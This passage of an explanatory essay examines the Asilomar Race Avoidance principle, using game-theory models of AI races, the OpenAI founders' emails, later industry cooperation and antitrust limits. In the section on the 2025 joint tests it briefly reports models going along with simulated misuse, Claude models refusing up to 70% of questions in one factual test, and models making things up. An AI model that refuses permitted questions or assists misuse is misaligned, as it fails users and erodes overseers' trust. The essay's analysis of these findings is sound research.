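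Others did not distinguish between the two kinds of race. The day after the principles came out, *Newsweek* put an "artificial intelligence arms race" in its headline, with Musk and Hawking warning against it. Someone who read only the headline would not have learned that the arms race in Principle 18 was about weapons, or that another principle was about companies. MIRI's newsletter, whose readers knew the field well, described the principles as including "cautions regarding arms races".

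FLI's own article about companies mixed up the two meanings. "Competition is good, and an arms race is bad," Lin told Conn, before asking how to get people to cooperate to avoid one. He was discussing the Race Avoidance principle, and he seems to have used "arms race" to mean any competition that has gone too far. That usage is common in everyday English, but it is confusing here because the Asilomar principles use the same term for autonomous weapons.

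By 2019 the merged version had reached the research literature. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI, wrote that the Asilomar AI Principles "commit the many signatories to arms race avoidance". Their paper is about competition between companies, so they probably meant the fifth principle but called it something like the name of the eighteenth. "Commit" is also too strong, since FLI had presented the principles as aspirations. The slip is a little unfortunate because the passage was about the value of spreading accurate information on what people in AI believe. In the next paragraph, they warned that unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric about AI might become self-fulfilling.

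The choice of words affects what people think they should do. It makes sense for two companies in a product race to agree on a safety test, but in an arms race, an engineer who tells the rival country about a flaw in its AI may look like a traitor.

### When talk of a race causes one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the best-known warning about this kind of language. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge, and both had attended Asilomar, according to Conn's list of attendees. They wrote the paper in November 2017, ten months after the conference. According to its page at their research centre, the paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, which several of the competing companies had founded, sponsored the award.

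Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about both an actual race to develop AI and the story that there was one. They thought either could encourage "corner-cutting on safety and governance" or make conflict more likely. The story had some basis in their view, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI. But people were increasingly describing AI development in general as a race for strategic advantage, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe it that would encourage collaboration.

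A story can cause a race when companies base their decisions on what they expect from each other. This cannot happen in the earlier example of two companies, because each makes $15 million more by skipping its safety tests whatever the other does. Suppose instead that a company that skips the tests alone stands out, and the public punishes it by buying $20 million less from it. If both companies skip the tests, neither stands out, so they lose no extra sales.

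| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A $50m, B $50m | A $20m, B $45m |
| A skips the tests | A $45m, B $20m | A $35m, B $35m |

Now A should test if it expects B to test, and skip if it expects B to skip. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will test, it can expect to make $44 million by testing and $43 million by skipping, so it tests. Then A's managers read a series of articles about the ruthless AI race, and their estimate falls to 70%. Testing is now worth $41 million and skipping $42 million, so A skips the tests. If B's managers read the same articles, B skips them too. Each company is then $15 million worse off than if both had tested, even though only their beliefs about each other have changed.

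The break-even point in this example is 75%. A few alarming headlines won't sway companies that trust each other much more than that, or companies that already expect the worst. The warning therefore matters most for undecided rivals, which reasonably describes some AI developers in 2017. They had signed a list of principles together but had no way of checking on one another.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, strengthens the warning. It argues that a race makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". As a remedy, it proposes that people stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups, but it also accepts that an AI race has long since established itself in practice. If so, a change of vocabulary would help only a little, because companies would still compete for the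 same employees and customers.

Anyone who wants to prevent a race also has the awkward problem of having to talk about it in order to warn people. In the August article, Conn pleaded for cooperation but also told readers that an AI race might already be under way and that Chinese companies were hoping to "beat" Western ones. FLI could have reduced the problem slightly by calling the fifth principle "Cooperation on Safety", which would have described the sentence better and given headline writers less reason to mention a race.

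In later years, companies had their own reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea to argue against AI safety regulation in an essay that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In 2017, by contrast, FLI had mentioned a race as a reason for more care.

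### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The emails between OpenAI's founders show how some of the people at Asilomar talked about a competitor in his absence. They became public largely because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, but OpenAI also published some itself to show that Musk had once wanted the organisation to become a for-profit company. Both sides therefore had an interest in which messages came out, and the collection does not include DeepMind's view of OpenAI. But Musk, Altman and Sutskever wrote these messages without expecting outsiders to read them, which makes them more revealing than anything the three said on stage.

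OpenAI began as an attempt to get ahead of Google. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Altman, at least, saw racing and safety as compatible. He also wanted the technology to belong to the world, and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

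Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that OpenAI could be neutral. In November 2015 he wrote that he wanted people to talk about humanity winning, rather than any particular company. But OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff by the day it launched, 11 December. That day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and he told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be planning to "go to war over this". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

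In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building human-level AI within two or three years was probably more than 10%, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Less than a year later, he and Hassabis sat on the same panel at Asilomar.

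The conference did not end the rivalry. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed in order to build safe AGI:

- the best AI results each year;
- 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, as soon as possible;
- a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55;
- "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

These are the plans of someone who intends to win a race, and he had been at Asilomar six months earlier. They are still compatible with the Race Avoidance principle, which does not discourage buying computers. None of the four items is about safety work, but the same email reported progress on defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. A week later, Sutskever noted that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in its latest research, so OpenAI's work was helping a rival, though with making AI more capable rather than safer.

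The next day, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's AI plan and wrote that "they" would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He thought this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually making OpenAI a government project. Within two years, OpenAI's founders had come to worry about the Chinese government as well as Google.

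OpenAI's founders mainly feared that DeepMind would gain too much power, rather than that it would be careless. In September 2017, during a dispute over who should control the new company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", but objected that Musk's own terms would let him do the same. Common safety standards would have done little to calm this fear, because an AI that passed every test and reliably obeyed its owner would be an excellent tool for a dictator. Greene thought that people race because they expect to get most of the benefits themselves, but people can also race for a seemingly unselfish reason, which is to keep AGI away from competitors they distrust.

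The same distrust extended to attempts at cooperation. OpenAI had joined the Partnership on AI around the time of the Asilomar conference, according to MIRI's newsletter. A year later, Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He said this while recommending the Partnership's head for OpenAI's board on the grounds that she would bring credibility.

That email, of 31 January 2018, also has the clearest private statement of what race avoidance could mean. Brockman wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He listed this under "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was also thinking about OpenAI's reputation. Musk had written earlier that day that OpenAI was on a path of "certain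 failure relative to Google". He answered Brockman by forwarding a message from Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, and agreeing with its view that only Tesla had any hope of competing with Google.

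## Why would competing developers cut corners, and can cooperation stop them?

In July 2017, while OpenAI's founders were privately working out how to get ahead of DeepMind, Musk spoke about AI to a meeting of American state governors. He wanted regulators to make developers pause until they were sure their work was safe, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017). Musk said the regulators would have to do this for "all the teams in the game", because otherwise shareholders would ask a company why it was not developing AI faster when its competitor was.

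Greene's explanation was selfishness. As he told Conn, developers who cut corners were putting their private good above the public good.

These explanations call for different remedies. Greene's implies that developers would behave better if they cared more about the public, faced more criticism or had to share the benefits. If Musk was right, even a company with a conscientious chief executive could cut corners, because a careful company would lose to a careless one. Only a rule that covered every competitor would then help, and an American regulator could not impose one because it has no power to make a Chinese laboratory pause. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country trying to build human-level AI first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices", although they do not think China is determined to race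 to superintelligence yet.

The original example of two companies has both motives. If B tests its product, A makes $15 million more by skipping its own tests, which is the temptation Greene described. If B skips, A loses $15 million by testing, which is the pressure Musk described. In the later version, angry customers removed the temptation to skip alone but not the pressure, so A still skipped its tests if it was less than 75% sure that B would test.

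### A model of the race

More than three years before the Asilomar conference, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combined the two motives in a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016.

Each team in the model has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of building a profitable AI rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of profit and a 40% chance of disaster.

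A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing to that rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5. That would give the second team almost a 50% chance of success, worth about 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it an 80% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth only 0.4, so it would choose to overtake.

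To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.6. The second team would now have to drop to 0.3 to overtake, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the second team, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. The leader wins with a 40% risk of disaster.

In general, if the leader has safety level *s* and a lead of *d*, overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With the same lead of 0.3 but an enmity of 1, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70%. The formula gives these risks for other leads:

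| Leader's lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Under the formula, a close rival forces even the best team to take risks, as Musk thought. But if teams do not mind who wins, they have no reason to cut corners, which fits Greene's view that people race for benefits they expect to keep.

The model doesn't require anyone to be selfish. A team that causes a disaster gains nothing from it, so a team can fear disaster as much as the public does and still accept a 40% risk of one. In the model, the OpenAI founders' fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis would also count as enmity and have the same effect as wanting all the profits.

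### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. To their surprise, they also found that teams tend to take bigger risks when they know more about one another.

Their formulas show both effects. Suppose enmity is 1 and the largest possible gap in capability is twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. With two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the corresponding figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

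A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether a rival is close behind, so it has no particular reason to panic. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead knows it has to take risks. It is usually safer for each team to know only its own capability than for all capabilities to be public, but this can reverse when enmity is low. Complete ignorance is safest in either case. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take big risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

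More recent work supports the finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. In a large enough market, the modelled firms also race to build AGI even though they can expect reaching it to leave them worse off, which is an extreme form of Musk's predicament.

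To make the race safer, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They also suggested steering research towards kinds of AI for which skimping on safety saves little time. They were less sure whether teams should keep their progress secret, because secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement.

The model leaves out much of what restrains ordinary companies, including customers who might leave, courts and regulators. Its teams race only once, for a single prize, so none can punish a rival for cutting corners in an earlier race. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that dropping precautions always makes a team faster. The percentages therefore show how risk depends on leads and enmity in the model, but they are not estimates for any real race.

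### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar situation on people. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. That risk was 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who always played unsafe, depending on the version. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan for the last one.

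The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns among 338 participants, they found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this pattern was weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

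These results favour Musk's explanation, because people were reacting to their rivals. But the researchers found the patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The game also did not fairly test Greene's explanation, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could sacrifice the public good for a private one. Participants who played unsafe in the first round, before seeing their opponent do anything, also tended to play unsafe later, which suggests that some of them would take risks without pressure from a rival.

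### What makes cooperation worthwhile

In their 2019 paper on responsible AI development, Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The version of the two-company example in which customers are angry shows how these conditions work.

| Condition | What it means | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to test | A becomes more confident in B |
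| Shared upside | Both do well if both test | $50m becomes $60m |
| Low exposure | A company that tests alone loses little | $20m becomes $30m |
| Low advantage | A company that skips alone gains little | $45m becomes $35m |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both skip | $35m becomes $25m |

Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the trust A needs from 75% to 50%. Companies that trust each other little can therefore still cooperate if the payoffs are right, and each may then trust the other more because it can see that the other has good reason to test.

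Askell and colleagues also asked why other industries do not race to the bottom on safety. A drug company has a lot to gain from selling a medicine before its rivals do, but they answered that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe medicines. These pressures were weaker for AI. Customers could not easily judge whether a complex system was safe, and often neither could its developer. Some of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the product. In a catastrophe, the damage might be far more than a company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough.

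An industry can sometimes regulate itself. Askell and colleagues compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

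The paper's four proposed strategies are:

- Correct false beliefs about AI, such as the idea that companies can ignore its risks or that their interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on research that helps everyone, such as ways to prove that a system behaves as intended.
- Let outsiders see and criticise more of the development process.
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. A careful company might get early access to the newest computer chips, for example.

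Joint research could make testing cheaper, so that a careful company loses less if its rival skips the tests. The research would have to comply with competition law, which stops companies from disguising price-fixing as cooperation. Openness helps companies check on one another, and Askell and colleagues suggested increasing it gradually. If two companies reveal a little at a time, neither can gain much by cheating at any one step.

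This advice mostly concerns different facts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about information, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival is only a month behind, but relax if it learns that the rival has finished its safety tests. It could share its own tests without showing how close it is to a breakthrough, although a detailed report on a system's dangers would also reveal something about the system's abilities.

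Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis treated each company as either cooperating or not, when real companies invest in safety to different degrees. They also noted that a company might neglect safety without meaning to, or be unable to tell whether its rival has kept an agreement. Being first is not always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the pioneer. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to hurry than most of these models suggest.

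### When regulation helps

A regulator can change the payoffs directly, as Musk wanted. But *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that enforcing safety could help, have no effect or cause harm, depending on the race. Han received one of FLI's 2018 grants.

In one evolutionary model, many developers race against one another and copy the strategies that earn the most. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. The table shows what happens in a short race for a huge prize if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast.

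| Risk of disaster | Best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Can do harm |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | None |

If unsafe work carries a 50% risk of disaster and everyone works unsafely, developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast but lose half of them, so they earn only 75% of what they would earn if everyone were safe. Unsafe work still spreads, because an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. At a 20% risk, developers who all work unsafely keep 80% of their prizes and earn 20% more than if everyone were safe, so making them all slow down would leave them worse off.

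The last calculation counts only the developers' own earnings. Han and colleagues also considered disasters that hurt the other competitors, and their results held. But if a disaster hurts people outside the race, as Greene feared, safe work may be better for society even at a 20% risk. The model gives regulators a good reason to ask how dangerous a system is before regulating it, but they should not take the 33% threshold literally.

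In a long race, developers depend more on what they earn before anyone wins the big prize, and safe strategies can spread without much help. At some of these race lengths, developers are so cautious that they would do better by taking more risks, and the researchers suggested encouraging them to do so.

Who competes with whom can also reduce the need for regulation. In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to race every other. When Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues gave a few developers far more connections than the rest in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe work became much less common. They suggested that a regulator might influence a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected members.

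### Can rivals slow down by themselves?

Most of these models suggest that racing is hard to avoid without outside help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dispute this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to.

In their model, each firm can change the speed of its AI development at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

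The firms' behavior depends on the danger, which the economists express as a rate of disaster over time. They found two thresholds for this rate, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival improves. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

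Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because each would do better by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, a firm will race if its rival always races, but both can also keep pace with safety research indefinitely, each holding back because it expects the other to do the same. Above 1, always racing at full speed is no longer sensible, even against a rival that does so. The danger is great enough that the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival catches up a little.

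So a race does not have to end in corner-cutting, even between selfish firms. The argument relies on both firms knowing how great the danger is and how far safety research has progressed, but real developers disagree about both. A firm that underestimates the danger may race when it would do better to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The Research Funding principle can therefore help prevent races as well as make individual systems safer.

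Fudenberg and Koh differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effects of information about rivals' progress. They think firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, because hidden progress makes cheating more attractive. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, so they cannot use what they learn to catch a cheat and respond. Developers who watch one another for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, at least until one of them is about to win a decisive advantage.

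In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan modelled three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each may use to make its AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

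Gan's calculation also gives a rough way to weigh Greene's explanation against Musk's. In it, each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, which resembles Greene's point about private and public good, and competes for a commercial prize, as Musk described. Competition accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the share falls to 44%. Both causes matter on these figures, but Gan counts only what the laboratories themselves stand to lose, so the calculation probably understates the harm to others that worried Greene.

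If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the effect is much smaller than under a common rule. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise about speed does little unless it binds every laboratory.

The result for safety standards fits the Race Avoidance principle less well. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, instead of the 5% Gan initially assumes, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Under Gan's assumptions, a shared speed limit, which is not part of the principle, would reduce the risk far more.

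### What could words change?

The Race Avoidance principle could most easily affect trust. Suppose that A, in the example with angry customers, thinks there is a 70% chance that B will test, just below the 75% A needs to test its own product. Then B signs the principle. If every company that plans to test would sign, but only half of those that plan to skip would, A should raise its estimate to 82% and test. If nine out of ten companies that plan to skip would also sign, A's estimate rises only to 72%, and it still skips.

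Signing was easy and nobody checked on signatories, so a careless company had little reason to refuse. A signature was therefore weak evidence of good intentions. The conversations at Asilomar may have been better evidence, since an interest in safety is harder to fake through several days of questions from experts.

Shared principles might also reduce enmity if they convinced rivals that they wanted similar things. But the OpenAI emails show that Musk and Sutskever still distrusted Hassabis after all three had attended the conference. Persuading developers that a disaster was possible, and would hurt them too, might have done more to restrain them, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if the danger is great enough. The fifth principle does not describe any danger, though Principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, comes closer.

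Stating the principle cannot reduce the number of competitors, lengthen the leader's lead or shrink the prize. In the original example, trust would not have helped either, because each company did better by skipping the tests, whatever the other did. Somebody would have to change the incentives, for example by fining companies that skip the tests or by making the tests faster. If the teams developed a shared test that took one month instead of six, a company would gain a much smaller head start by skipping it. Developing that test together would count as active cooperation under the principle.

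## Did rival developers cooperate on safety afterwards?

Rival developers have worked together on safety several times since 2017, but usually in ways that left each company to choose its own precautions. The Race Avoidance principle is more demanding, because it requires teams to cooperate actively and in a way that keeps them from cutting corners on safety. Even where companies met this standard, the principle may not have influenced them. They also faced bad publicity, government pressure and Chinese competition, and the oldest of their joint efforts, the Partnership on AI, began before the Asilomar conference.

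### Five joint efforts

| Year | Arrangement | Who took part at first | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Strive towards eight tenets |
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Support safety research and share good practice |
| 2024 | Seoul safety commitments | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework and stay within its risk limits |
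| 2025 | Joint safety tests | Anthropic, OpenAI | Test each other's released models |
| 2026 | Joint statement on cryptography | Anthropic, OpenAI | Move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027 |

None of these promises included a fine for breaking them. The Partnership on AI gave rival developers a place to meet, but its tenets did not set a minimum standard for testing products before release. Baidu became its first Chinese member in 2018 and left in 2020, which removed one of the few formal links between American and Chinese developers.

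The Frontier Model Forum is a group of companies that build the most advanced models. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member that found that a common safety test didn't work in Welsh would therefore have had an official way to warn the other members. It is hard to tell how often members have used the agreement for such warnings, because they share this information privately.

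One use of the Forum became public in April, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through it to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. The copying technique, distillation, trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Stopping it may help safety if the copies lack the originals' safeguards, but it also protects the three companies' income.

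The Seoul commitments come closest to the wording of the fifth principle, because they are about standards. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu of China, agreed to publish frameworks defining how much risk from their AI would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their limit. But each company sets its own limit, so the two companies in the earlier example, one testing for six months and the other for one, could both honour the commitments in full.

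In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and no one was responsible for deciding which side was right.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one factual accuracy test, but were less likely than some of OpenAI's models to make things up. The companies remained rivals, and shortly before they published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaching its terms but kept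 access open for safety evaluations.

This was clearly active cooperation, since a competitor with different tests may catch what a company's own testers miss. But customers were already using the models, so the results came too late to delay a hasty launch. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models because they feared trouble with competition regulators. They may also have wanted to keep their newest work from each other.

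By December 2026 the two companies had another reason to act together. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. Each promised to move its systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Both had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

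In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) called this a rare joint statement. It is a fairly good example of rivals declining to cut corners, because either company could have won much attention by publishing its methods first. But each promised only to look after its own systems and models, and neither promised to let the other check. The government's involvement also makes it hard to know how much of the restraint came from trust between the companies.

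### What competition law allows

Rivals who want to go beyond parallel promises must consider competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. An agreed pause in developing AI products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

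Safety may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who had never bought anything from the companies, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

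Felstead's example is a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk.
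- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is higher, because one company's failed test can halt another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

Companies need firm commitments before they can rely on each other. A duty to notify rivals, a way to check on them and a penalty for cheating would make a pause more believable, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

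Most of what the Race Avoidance principle recommends carries less legal risk, because companies can design a test together or share its results without limiting what anyone can sell. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued in September 2026 that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. But ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that even an alliance to share sensitive security information could breach the Sherman Act.

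It can also be hard to tell a safety standard from an output limit. If two companies agree to test every product for at least four months, they have set a minimum standard, which the principle seems to need, but they have also agreed that neither will launch a product for at least that long.

Companies may avoid even a lawful agreement if they could spend years defending it in court. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public for views on new guidance, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets.

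That September, four leading developers faced a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that they had coordinated to slow down AI development, potentially at the expense of their paying subscribers. The allegation does not establish that they did.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an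 agreed slowdown needed special protection at all.

The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could protect whoever was ahead when it began. A law would avoid much of the problem. Felstead points out that if Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. They would also have less to fear from a careless rival. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. Manufacturers that complied did not have to worry about losing European sales to competitors that couldn't legally sell there.

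### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a much bolder promise than the Race Avoidance principle. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company would work out the details case by case, but it would typically start helping when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

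In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a clause committing the second team to help the leader instead of overtaking it could make a race far safer. A leader who knew it would get this help could take all the time it needed, so it would have no reason to cut corners. Under a safety standard, companies would still have that reason and would have to resist it.

But the leader would have to believe OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist it, and OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor qualifies. Its founders privately feared in 2017 that Hassabis would create a dictatorship, so they presumably would not have considered DeepMind value-aligned. The Charter also has no measure of how close a project is to AGI. Felstead sees reason to believe OpenAI will never implement the clause, and notes that doing so might be illegal. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it needs a rival's consent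 to assist it, so a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

Anthropic was a plausible candidate for the clause in 2026. Some of OpenAI's former senior staff had founded it, and it presented itself as especially careful. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. OpenAI nevertheless kept competing with it. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, which is easy to keep because it applies only once OpenAI admits that it is losing. OpenAI could argue that AGI was not close enough or that it was just as near to AGI itself.

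### The six-month pause that nobody took

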